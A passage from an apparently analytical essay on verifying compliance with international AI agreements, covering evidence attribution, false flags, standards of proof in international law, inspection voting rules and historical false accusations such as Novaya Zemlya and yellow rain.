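The strongest clue pointed to Lazarus, a group that Western governments link to North Korea. Part of the software erased files with a routine much like one Lazarus had used. Securelist considered this a weak link because the Lazarus version also renamed each file before deleting it. But the program also contained an exact copy of a Lazarus "Rich header", a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in a file, showing which versions of the tools built it.

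An exact match is very unlikely to happen by accident, but another attacker could have copied the header. The easier a clue is to plant, the weaker it is as evidence. Suppose the header would appear in half of all attacks by Lazarus and by accident in one in a million attacks by anyone else. A match would then be 500,000 times as likely if Lazarus were responsible as if someone else were. If other attackers copied the header in just 1 percent of their attacks, that ratio would fall to 50.

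The researchers exposed the copy by comparing the header with the rest of the program. The header listed different tools from the ones that had built the code, so Securelist concluded that somebody had deliberately taken it from a Lazarus file. Another version of the software, which someone in France uploaded to a malware-scanning service on the day of the opening ceremony, supported this conclusion.

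Clearing Lazarus didn't reveal who was responsible. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still called attribution an open question. It noted that the attackers had used a privacy service and a hosting company previously associated with Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, but anyone can rent those. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of cyberattacks that included this one.

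A verifier can check a suspicious shipping label the same way, against the invoice, the bank transfer and the signed reply from the chip.

### Who might frame a rival for covert training

A government that wanted to leave an AI agreement, or to justify sanctions, would benefit from evidence that its rival had cheated first. So might officials in either country who had opposed the agreement. An AI company could gain if inspectors closed a competitor's data centre, and a country outside the agreement could gain if the main members fell out. A real violator might also want inspectors to spend months investigating someone else.

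The accused government could even plant evidence against itself. If the verifier publicly accused an ordinary factory, fewer people would believe its next accusation.

Some sources lie for more personal reasons. The CIA suspected that Curveball lied to get permanent asylum, and its investigators found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had directed him. But they concluded that the group was directing another source, who had told American intelligence about a possible new nuclear facility.

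Nearly every accusation helps somebody, so motive alone is weak evidence of a frame-up. The verifier should also ask who had the means to fake the evidence, which depends partly on the rule that was allegedly broken. The rule whose violation is easiest to prove may also be the easiest to use in a frame-up. Seventeen H100s, one more than Scher and colleagues would allow together outside a monitored site, cost about $425,000 at Rahman's price, so a government could easily afford to plant them in a foreign company's warehouse. Faking a training run of 10^25 operations would take much more work, because the electricity use, network equipment and staff would all have to look right for weeks.

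### A working procedure

The verifier should begin by tracing each item to its origin and recording who first observed the fact, how they observed it and who has handled the information since. Some reports, like the electrician's, need to be split into what the witness saw and what he only heard. The Silberman-Robb commission found that analysts usually couldn't tell from a set of CIA reports whether they came from one source or several. The agencies also had no electronic record of which sources each finished report had used. With such a record, a verifier that discovered a forgery could find and correct every conclusion based on it.

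Governments will often refuse to name their sources, but they may answer a narrower question, such as whether their source is the broker the verifier already knows about. If a government won't answer even that, the verifier should also calculate the result assuming the source is that broker.

Next, the verifier groups items with the same origin and gives each group a single ratio. It also notes any innocent cause or assumption that could affect more than one group. It then recalculates the probability without each group in turn to see what the case depends on. For the fictional building, the probability would be 4.8 percent without the broker's evidence and 5.7 percent without the image. A CIA official who knew the Iraqi biological case told the commission that without Curveball, the case had one other human source, "but not much more".

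A separate team should then challenge the grouping by looking for connections that the original analysts missed, such as a shared employer, a common translator or a phrase that appears in two supposedly independent reports. The commission recommended teams that are "licensed to be troublesome", but warned that they shouldn't just argue for a more alarming conclusion. American intelligence agencies hadn't produced a single paper in 12 years on the possibility that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons. The commission also thought that such teams weren't enough, and that the original analysts had to test other explanations as they weighed each piece of evidence.

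Finally, the verifier should look for new evidence that would fail for different reasons than the existing evidence. Another witness who knows the broker would add little. A power meter's readings don't depend on what the broker said, so an alarm would raise the probability from 23 percent to about 84 percent, and a day without one would lower it to about 4 percent.

Even the meter may not be independent of the satellite image, because factories that need large cooling equipment may also be more likely to contain heavy machinery with a regular rhythm. If 20 percent of the innocent buildings with such cooling had such machinery, instead of 5 percent, an alarm from the meter would raise the probability only to 57 percent. The verifier could then watch the loading bay for a few weeks. A working factory takes in raw materials and sends out products, and neither the broker's story nor a misleading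 power reading would affect what the lorries carry.

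## Setting the standard of proof for each response

After correcting for the broker, the verifier puts the chance of an illegal training run in the fictional building at 23 percent. That is too low for a criminal conviction, but a fire brigade would respond to a much lower chance of a fire. How sure the verifier needs to be depends on what it proposes to do and how much harm a mistake would cause.

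### Deriving a threshold from the costs of error

The verifier can act against an innocent site or fail to act against a guilty one. Let p be the probability that the charge is true, A the cost of acting wrongly and B the cost of wrongly not acting. On average:

cost of acting = (1 - p) x A

cost of not acting = p x B

Acting is the cheaper choice when the first figure is smaller than the second, which happens when:

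p > A / (A + B)

The verifier doesn't have to express these harms in money, because the threshold depends only on their ratio. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a needless inspection does 1 unit of harm, mostly through exposed trade secrets and bad feeling, and that leaving a real secret site uninspected does 20. The threshold for an inspection is then 1/21, or 4.8 percent. For a public accusation with sanctions, suppose that accusing an innocent country does 9 units of harm and wrongly holding back does 1. The threshold is then 9/10, or 90 percent.

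B, the harm from missing a violation, is 20 for an inspection but only 1 for an accusation, because it depends on what the verifier would do instead. If the verifier doesn't inspect, the training will probably continue, whereas if it only holds off on accusing anyone, it can still inspect and accuse later.

| Response | Threshold | Average cost of acting at 23% | Average cost of not acting at 23% |
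|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 4.8% | 0.77 | 4.6 |
| Public accusation with sanctions | 90% | 6.9 | 0.23 |

The verifier should therefore inspect the building but not make an accusation. This conclusion holds even with considerable disagreement about the evidence. If the starting probability were 0.25 percent instead of 1 percent, the charge would be 7 percent likely to be true, and if it were 3 percent, the charge would be 48 percent likely. Both results justify an inspection but not an accusation. The first team reached 89 percent by wrongly treating the sources as independent, and even that figure falls just short of the threshold for an accusation.

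The conclusion is more sensitive to the estimates of harm. If the building were next to a secret military site and a needless inspection did 8 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 8/28, or 29 percent, and the verifier should not inspect at 23 percent. The 23 percent covers only the chips, the training and the size of the run, while an accusation against the state would also have to establish the operator's identity and the state's role. If each of these were 90 percent likely given the earlier elements, the full charge would be only 19 percent likely.

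With a starting probability of 1 percent, an inspection requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 5, and an accusation requires 891. The evidence so far has a ratio of 30. But the cooling equipment alone has a ratio of 5, so the rule would recommend inspecting all of the roughly 42 buildings, out of 200 on the list, that have it. If the agreement allowed only 20 inspections a year, each visit to a site with a 5 percent probability would take the place of a visit to a more suspicious one. The verifier should then inspect the most suspicious buildings first.

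### What the International Court of Justice has required

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) requires stronger proof for graver charges, though courts don't publish their thresholds as percentages. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain alleged that two Yugoslav warships had laid mines in collusion with Albania, and that Albania must in any case have known about the mines. According to the court's summary of the *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), a charge as grave as collusion needed a degree of certainty that Britain had not reached. The court accepted the lesser charge and held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5.

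In the Oil Platforms case, the ICJ (2003) applied a demanding standard of proof to a country that had already used force. The US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987, after a missile hit a tanker, and again in 1988, after a mine damaged the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts. The United States called the attacks self-defence, so it had to prove that Iran had attacked first. The court ruled that it had not proved this. Mines found near the frigate had serial numbers that matched those on Iranian mines, which the court considered highly suggestive but not conclusive. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained that the court never explained what standard the evidence had failed to meet.

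In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice (ICJ, 2007) required "fully conclusive" evidence that genocide had taken place, and applied the same standard to attributing the acts to Serbia. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) suggests that phrases like "fully conclusive" may be new names for a few familiar standards, the highest of which is near-certainty.

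The court requires stronger proof for graver charges, which takes account of the harm that a wrong verdict would do to the accused. It has less reason to consider the harm of waiting, because the events are usually over. The Gambia brought its genocide case against Myanmar in 2019 and got a judgment in November 2026. A training run in the fictional building would take 41 days, so a verifier that waited for fully conclusive evidence before doing anything would often get it after the model was finished.

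### Indirect evidence and the burden of proof

The burden of proof decides who loses if the evidence is inadequate. At the ICJ, whoever asserts a fact must prove it. Bosnia wanted the court to reverse this rule because Serbia had blacked out parts of its Supreme Defence Council's records. The ICJ declined, noting that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence.

A verifier of AI agreements would have the same difficulty, since the government it suspects controls the building. In Corfu Channel, the ICJ did not shift the burden of proof, but it allowed the accuser to rely more freely on indirect evidence. The court held that such evidence has particular weight when several linked facts lead logically to a single conclusion.

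Two sets of facts convinced the court that Albania knew about the mines. First, Albania guarded its waters closely and required ships to ask permission, yet when it learned of the minefield, it protested about the British fleet and not about the mines. Second, naval experts visited the area and concluded that ordinary lookouts must have noticed the minelaying, which took at least two hours.

Either set of evidence alone would have persuaded the court less. An AI verifier could look for a similar combination, such as evidence that a ministry had approved a building's special electricity supply and posted guards to keep inspectors out.

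Refusing access is evidence too, but innocent governments also refuse. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 percent of governments with an illegal training run would refuse an inspection, and 45 percent of those without one. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 and raise the probability for the fictional building from 23 to 38 percent. Reversing the burden of proof would mean treating the same refusal as conclusive.

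In the Myanmar judgment, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held a state responsible for committing genocide for the first time, and it relied heavily on indirect evidence. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explains that the court still required fully conclusive evidence, and that an intent to destroy the Rohingya had to be the "only reasonable inference". It weighed UN reports, witnesses and satellite images together. Because Myanmar had kept investigators out, the court drew inferences more freely about matters that only Myanmar could know. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) stresses that Myanmar still did not have to disprove the charge.

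Myanmar argued that it had been fighting insurgents. According to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026), the majority replied that a military aim can coexist with genocidal intent, and that the violence went beyond what a wish to punish could explain. Six of the 15 judges dissented. Akin reports that they thought the majority had failed to rule out other reasonable explanations and had diluted the standard by adding up background material. So even with agreed wording for the standard, judges who had seen the same evidence disagreed about whether it was enough.

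The "only reasonable inference" test would be very hard to meet in the case of the fictional building, because a hidden site serving paying customers would leave the same evidence. More evidence of that kind wouldn't help the verifier, which needs evidence of training.

The ICJ's treatment of sources in the Bosnia case is also useful. The court was cautious about material that came from a single source or was prepared specially for the case, and it preferred records made at the time by people with direct knowledge. It gave no weight to a prosecutor's decision to charge somebody with genocide. In 2005 judges at the Yugoslav tribunal had let a genocide charge against the Bosnian Serb politician Momčilo Krajišnik go forward, but they acquitted him of it in 2006 after hearing all the evidence. Similarly, an indictment for chip smuggling should add little to a verifier's estimate beyond the shipping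 papers and bank transfers it is based on.

An AI agreement can also reduce what an accuser has to prove. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence, so an accuser would have to prove that the training run took place but not its purpose.

### Reasonable grounds and substantiated accusations

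Inspectors often work to a lower standard than judges. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons set up a team in 2018 to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team needs "reasonable grounds" to believe a finding, a standard that is common among international fact-finding bodies and well below proof beyond reasonable doubt. In January 2023 it found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people.

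The team isn't a court and can't punish anyone, but its findings have consequences. Its first report came out in 2020. Syria failed to meet the demands that followed, and in April 2021 the organisation's members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. The decision rule would support a fairly low standard for a penalty like this, because the members could restore the rights if the finding turned out to be wrong, whereas an air strike would be harder to undo.

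Findings made to a lower standard of proof can also support a case that must meet a higher one. Aceris Law notes that the ICJ generally relied on the factual reports of the UN's fact-finding mission in Myanmar because the mission had used sound methods and corroborated what it was told. The court gave no weight to outsiders' legal conclusions. It also held that a state must investigate once there are reasonable grounds to suspect genocide or a related offence, which is a much lower threshold than the threshold for finding the state guilty.

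The rule for cyberattacks is vaguer. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed that accusations that a state has committed wrongful acts "should be substantiated". The group added that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government. The General Assembly endorsed the group's report, but the report doesn't define how much evidence is enough or who should see it. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, argued that international law doesn't oblige a state to publish the evidence behind an accusation.

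### Voting rules as standards of proof

An agreement can also set a standard of proof through its voting rules, even if its text never states one. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council must vote for an inspection, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite default. When a member state requests a challenge inspection, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. The council is supposed to block a request only if it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

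Suppose that every council member votes purely on the evidence, and that their thresholds for an inspection are spread evenly from 0 to 50 percent. Under the test-ban rule, the evidence has to meet the 30th-lowest threshold among 51 members, which is about 29 percent. Under the chemical weapons rule, it only has to meet the 11th-lowest among 41, which is about 13 percent. Inspectors could therefore visit a site like the fictional building, at 23 percent, under the chemical weapons rule but not under the test-ban rule.

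Real delegates also vote with their allies. A country with 22 allies on the test-ban council could avoid inspection however strong the evidence was. Under the chemical weapons rule, it would need 31.

A permissive rule may still go unused. No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, although several governments accused others of cheating. A country that requests one has to reveal its suspicion, and perhaps a source, and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing.

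### Triggers in proposed AI agreements

Proposals for AI agreements use similar wording for their triggers but give the decision to very different people.

| Agreement | Written trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty, inspection | Evidence of a possible nuclear explosion | 30 of 51 council members |
| Chemical weapons, challenge inspection | A member's concern about possible non-compliance | The requesting state, unless 31 of 41 council members object |
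| Scher and colleagues, challenge inspection | "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities | The whole Executive Council, at first the United States and China |
| Scher and colleagues, sabotage or military action | "Credible evidence" of a violation, under way or imminent | Any member alone, with a review afterwards |
| War on the Rocks, access to a site | Evidence that suggests non-compliance | A technical secretariat that both countries govern |

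Scher and colleagues set a seemingly low standard of proof for inspections, requiring only credible information, but the Executive Council must agree to each inspection unanimously. China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory. The host country must also approve the inspectors, and it has 24 hours to let them in once the council has agreed.

The same draft requires no vote for sabotage or military action. A member with credible evidence could disable another country's data centre and explain itself afterwards, but inspecting the data centre would require that country's consent. The decision rule implies that an attack should face the stricter requirements, because a mistaken attack does far more harm than a mistaken inspection.

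The draft does limit attacks. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and except in emergencies a member must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues also argue that no agreement can stop a country from defending itself, so it is better to write down the conditions. These conditions would be more convincing if the accused couldn't block an inspection that might make an attack unnecessary. The council could copy the chemical weapons rule, or at least exclude the accused country from the vote.

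Under the War on the Rocks proposal, the technical secretariat would act first, comparing chip records with other monitoring and requesting access when the two don't match. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one. That would help in a crisis, when each side has an incentive to choose the standard that suits its case.

### Three inspections or seven

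The number of inspections an agreement allows also affects how much proof a government will want before using one. In 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not seismological ones. An inspection could reassure the government that carried it out, but it also gave that government a chance to spy.

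The fictional country shows what was at stake. If it has a secret programme, ten of its 200 candidate buildings belong to it. Suppose inspectors choose buildings at random and always recognise a secret site when they visit one. They would have the following chances of finding at least one of the ten within a year:

| Inspections a year | Chance of finding the programme |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14% |
| 7 | 31% |
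| 20 | 66% |

The last row is the yearly maximum for each country in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Good intelligence would raise all three figures, because inspectors could start with the most suspicious buildings.

It is hard to say which side was unreasonable in 1963. Seven visits would have been more than twice as likely as three to catch a violation like this one, but would still have missed it more than half the time. A government that thought three visits were useless should have had serious doubts about seven, and one that could accept three visits by foreign inspectors might have been able to accept four more. But both governments had to defend their number at home.

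### Al-Kibar and the difference between a reactor and a weapons programme

Governments with the same evidence can choose different responses, as happened over al-Kibar in eastern Syria. In the spring of 2007 Israel gave the United States photographs taken inside a large building near the Euphrates. The photographs appeared to show a nuclear reactor similar to the one at Yongbyon, which North Korea had used to make plutonium for bombs.

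American intelligence agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor. They had only low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they hadn't found a plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel or anyone designing a bomb. Low confidence here means that the evidence is thin, not that the claim is probably false. Michael Hayden, then the director of the CIA, later wrote that his agency could think of no other use for the reactor.

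The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb Syria's reactor. According to his memoirs, Bush told Olmert in July that he couldn't justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said the reactor was part of a weapons programme. The agencies' mistakes about Iraq were only a few years old. Bush proposed exposing the reactor publicly and demanding that Syria dismantle it, with force in reserve. Vice President Dick Cheney argued for an American strike, but by his own account nobody else in the room agreed.

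Israel destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. Its leaders feared that diplomacy would give Syria time to start the reactor, and that bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material. Israel kept silent about the attack until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. Syria denied having a reactor, cleared the ruins and put up another building.

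The International Atomic Energy Agency learned of the evidence only in April 2008, when the United States made it public. Its inspectors visited once, that June, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought improbable, and refused further visits to related sites. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, which took no action.

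Israel, the United States and the agency needed proof of different things. Israel acted on proof of a reactor, Bush wanted proof of a weapons programme, and the agency had only to show that Syria had failed to declare a nuclear site. The harm from waiting or being wrong also differed. For Israel, a hostile neighbour's reactor was an urgent danger, and waiting would soon make an attack much worse. For the United States, the danger was more distant, and another war based on faulty intelligence would have been a disaster. For the agency, waiting did little harm because the building was already gone.

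An AI verifier could be in Bush's position, confident that a hidden site is full of chips but unsure what they are for. If the agreement required countries to declare such sites, the verifier could establish a breach, as the agency did with Syria, without determining whether the chips were used for training.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Some strategists would have governments act on much weaker evidence than a court would require, because waiting could be fatal. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks that degrade its training runs and escalating as far as strikes on data centres. Fear of sabotage would discourage states from trying. They believe the AI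 superpowers are already in this position.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the only state with superintelligence could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, leaving its rivals at its mercy. They also argue that if that state lost control of the AI, every country would be in danger. A rival that waits for proof may therefore lose the ability to respond.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts part of this argument into mathematics. In a nuclear standoff, a country will strike first only if the prize is worth more than:

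(I + (1 - π) x D) / π

Here I is the cost of the strike, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must exceed 102 to make a strike worthwhile when the chance of success is 1 in 2, and 910 when it is 1 in 10. Fear of retaliation keeps the peace here, but in the paper's model of the AI race, the winner dominates so completely that the loser can't retaliate. The damage from a possible catastrophe also drops out of the formula for when to deploy the AI, so it doesn't deter anyone.

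The argument for requiring more proof is that mistakes could start a war. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that nobody knows what other states' red lines on AI are, or how they would react to an attack on their data centres. It also warns that a lead of several months could be enough to provoke such an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. A false accusation would add to that risk if it destroyed an agreement and restarted the race.

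Both arguments fit into the decision rule. Suppose that bombing a data centre has a 5 percent chance of starting a war that would cost 1,000 units, for an average cost of 50 whether or not the site is guilty. If L is the loss from letting a guilty site finish its work, bombing is worthwhile only when:

p > 50 / L

If L is 20, as it is for the fictional building, no probability is high enough to justify a strike, because the strike would do more harm than the training run. If the model would give its owner a decisive advantage and L is 1,000, the threshold is 5 percent, about the same as for an inspection. If there is a 10 percent chance that the advantage would be decisive, L averages 118 and the threshold is 42 percent. All these values for harm are invented, and another country's war planners would choose different ones. So the dispute is mostly about L, and better evidence about what happened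 inside the building won't settle it.

For a single hidden site, a low L seems more plausible. The fictional building could train a model with about as much compute as the best of 2024. AI Futures Project estimates that even a far larger covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better algorithms could shorten that considerably. The building might also belong to a larger programme, in which case the loss from ignoring it would be greater.

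Covert sabotage is more tempting than bombing because a mistaken attack does less harm. If a mistaken cyberattack did 4 units of harm and letting the training finish did 20, the threshold for sabotage would be 4/24, or 17 percent. The verifier's 23 percent would be enough, although about three out of four attacks made at that probability would hit innocent sites. But if an inspection could find the run in time to stop it, waiting for one might do only 2 units of harm, and the threshold would rise to 67 percent.

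*Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that sabotage would stay under control. Sabotage could slow AI development without escalation only if the main powers shared some basic beliefs and rivals could do enough damage covertly. The paper also expects progress in chips and algorithms to make any such system temporary. But it accepts that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation, and that slowing development would leave more time to solve technical problems. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to reduce the risk of escalation by agreeing on escalation ladders, building data centres far from cities and making them more transparent. Transparency would also give a rival better evidence before it attacked.

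How long a verifier can wait depends on how much of the run is left. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an accused country has five days to explain itself and, once the council approves an inspection, another 24 hours to open the site. If the council took a day to decide, the process would last a week, in which the fictional building could perform about 1.7 x 10^24 operations, or a sixth of its limit. That delay is tolerable early in a run, but in the last week the response could come too late, because the owner can copy a finished model to another site in minutes, and destroying the chips would then not remove it.

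## Avoiding and correcting false accusations

Nearly all the sites a verifier checks will be innocent, so even an accurate test can flag more innocent sites than guilty ones. The verifier therefore needs a way to catch its mistakes before it accuses anyone and to withdraw any accusation it later finds was wrong.

### One guilty site among 1,000

Suppose a country has 1,000 sites with power meters and one of them is hiding an illegal training run. The error rates below come from simulations by Kimpson and colleagues. One set is for a single five-minute reading of an operator that uses no concealment, and the other is for a full day's readings of an operator using the strongest concealment they tried.

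| Test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Guilty sites flagged, on average | Innocent sites flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 96% | 1% | 0.96 | 10 | 9% |
| One day | 87% | 0.1% | 0.87 | 1 | 47% |

The day-long test misses more training runs, but a flag from it means much more because it produces a tenth as many false alarms.

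These figures are for testing each site once. A verifier that ran the five-minute test around the clock would get 288 results a day from each site and about 2,900 false alarms a day across the country. The day-long test would produce about one false alarm a day, or 365 a year.

The obvious remedy is to test a flagged site again the next day. If the false alarms are random, an innocent site has only a one in a million chance of two in a row. But some innocent sites may contain machinery with a rhythm like that of training, and the meter would flag those every day. Suppose there are five of them, and that a meter that catches the illegal run on one day catches it again on the next:

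0.87 / (0.87 + 5) = 0.15

So a site with repeated flags would still be innocent 85 percent of the time, however many days the tests continued.

Under the thresholds for the fictional country (4.8 percent for an inspection and 90 percent for a public accusation), any of these flags would justify an inspection but not an accusation. A flag also shouldn't trigger automatic action, such as cutting off a site's power or chip deliveries, because about ten of every 11 sites flagged by the five-minute test would be innocent.

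People who monitor nuclear tests face the same problem. Smith (1997) reports in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* that the planned global network would have to sort through roughly 20,000 seismic disturbances a year. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would mean about 200 false suspicions of a nuclear test a year.

### The tremor near Novaya Zemlya

On 16 August 1997 seismometers recorded a magnitude 3.5 tremor near Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island where Russia has a nuclear test site. Russia had signed the test-ban treaty the year before. Satellites had photographed equipment going into holes there, with cables leading to nearby buildings. One American analyst called the activity "a dead ringer" for past tests.

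Seismologists estimate how far away a tremor is from the delay between its faster P waves and slower S waves. Each second of delay means about 8 kilometres of distance. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) explains that the tremor and the test site happened to be almost the same distance from a station at Lahti in Finland, so the delay matched that of a Soviet test in 1990. Data from another Finnish station, at Kevo, showed that the tremor was at least 80 kilometres from the test site, but Kevo wasn't part of the American monitoring system and the analysts didn't use its data.

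A CIA-chaired committee of specialists from several agencies also threw out the signals from Russia and Sweden because it considered the sensors poorly calibrated. According to Smith, the committee decided that the tremor was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. Its alert to policymakers left out this doubt and mistakenly gave the coordinates of an earlier Russian test. Yet an international data centre near Washington had placed the tremor offshore about an hour after it happened.

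The United States protested to Moscow on 20 August, and the suspicion became public a week later. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Russia denied the accusation and demanded an apology. Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August that the tremor was offshore, and in early September the committee agreed. The US government still took more than two months to rule out a nuclear explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997).

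On 4 November the CIA (1997) released an outside panel's finding that the tremor was almost certainly not nuclear, though the panel couldn't say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. Van der Vink and colleagues were more confident that it was an earthquake, because the S waves at Kevo were large compared with the P waves, as they are when rock slides along a fault.

The satellite analysts had been partly right. The panel agreed that Russia was carrying out weapons-related experiments at the site. Moscow said these involved no nuclear fission, and if so, the treaty allowed them. The coincidence was also less remarkable than it looked. Seismometers recorded four earthquakes at the Nevada test site on the day of a similar American experiment.

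### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 American newspapers reported that North Korea was digging a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri. North Korea had frozen its plutonium production under a 1994 agreement in return for fuel oil and the promise of new power reactors. The Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say* reported that intelligence analysts believed the complex would hold a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. They had some reason to. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the dams and pipeline there could have been part of a reactor's cooling system. The military crew digging the complex had also built the nuclear centre at Yongbyon, although such a crew presumably digs tunnels for other purposes too.

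Quinones had already argued in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that Washington should demand an inspection before drawing conclusions. Washington did not get one until the following May. North Korea first asked for $300 million, then accepted food aid. Froscher (2019), in *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, puts the aid at 400,000 tons, while NTI puts it at 600,000. The United States insisted that the food was purely humanitarian.

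Fourteen Americans visited North Korea's Kumchangni site in May 1999. According to the State Department's report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex, crossing them several times by routes they chose. Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The US government concluded that the tunnels' size and layout were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, though FAS's *Kumchangni* notes that the site could have held one after substantial modifications.

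The visit established that North Korea wasn't breaking the agreement there at the time. The team couldn't tell what the tunnels were for, because the work hadn't reached the stage when nuclear equipment would normally arrive, as a State Department spokesman acknowledged in *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999). *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second team found the site unchanged in May 2000.

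Froscher, a former CIA analyst, calls the episode an embarrassment and thinks a prior belief helped cause it. In 1994 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had told Congress that North Korea would continue its weapons programme whatever agreements it signed. Analysts who are sure that a secret site exists somewhere are likely to think they have found one. The belief had some basis, since by 2002 American agencies had evidence that North Korea was trying to enrich uranium elsewhere. The inspectors had cleared only one site, which is much easier than showing that a whole country has no secret weapons work.

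### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused Soviet-backed forces in Laos and Cambodia of using fungal poisons as weapons. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Perry Robinson, 2008) describes the main evidence. Refugees and resistance fighters reported about 400 attacks, often describing a yellow rain that fell from aircraft. Some handed over yellow-spotted leaves and stones, and a laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported finding the poisons, called trichothecenes, in samples from the area.

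In January 1982 a British government scientist examined one of the yellow samples under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Scientists in several countries examined roughly 100 samples, and all of them were mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the attackers had added the pollen to make people inhale the poison. In March 1984 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and two bee specialists were in northern Thailand when a swarm of wild honeybees flew over, too high to see easily, and covered an acre or more with droppings. The spots looked just like the refugees' samples. Chinese scientists had attributed a similar scare to bee droppings in 1977.

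The interviews were unreliable too. The first American teams spoke only to refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, and asked leading questions. From 1983 another American team interviewed some of the witnesses again. One man who had described seeing six deaths "with his own eyes" now said he had only heard about them. A US Army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples for trichothecenes and found none. British, Swedish and French government laboratories found none either. The Minnesota laboratory had handled large amounts of the same poisons in earlier research, so it may have contaminated its samples.

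Some researchers still think the attacks happened. *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (Katz and Singer, 2007) reviewed more than 8,500 pages of declassified documents and concluded that they strongly, but not definitively, support the claim that chemical or biological weapons were used. Katz and Singer point out that the bee theory doesn't explain similar reports from Afghanistan or the trichothecenes in blood and urine. They also found that refugees' reports from 1979 to 1982 matched other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths, more than 60 percent of the time. That match is weak evidence of poison, because ordinary bombing and smoke would also produce it.

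The two sides even disagree about whether the laboratory found positives among unexposed people. Katz and Singer count 26 positive results among 146 alleged victims and none among the unexposed people tested for comparison. Meselson and Perry Robinson cite a 1987 Army document that lists 24 positives among 146 unexposed people. The totals are so similar that the two papers may be describing some of the same people under different labels. Good records of where each sample came from would settle this, but Katz and Singer acknowledge that such records are missing.

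Bees are a convincing explanation for the yellow spots, and laboratories from four countries failed to find the poison, which is strong evidence against the original charge. Neither pair of authors is neutral, since Meselson led the criticism at the time and Katz was a consultant to the State Department. The American team in Thailand reported in 1985 that the information about Laos was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. The US government never publicly acknowledged this finding or withdrew the charge.

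### Safeguards, from a private question to a withdrawal

A verifier that suspects a site should begin with a private question. In 1997 the United States approached Moscow privately, but with a protest rather than a question. It also prepared a statement to use if the story leaked, which mentioned an event with "explosive characteristics". A neutral statement would have done less harm. The question should include the time, the place and the measurement that caused concern. If Washington had sent Moscow the coordinates in its alert, Russia could have pointed out that they were wrong. For the fictional building, the verifier could ask what the 10 megawatts are for without mentioning the broker or the electrician.

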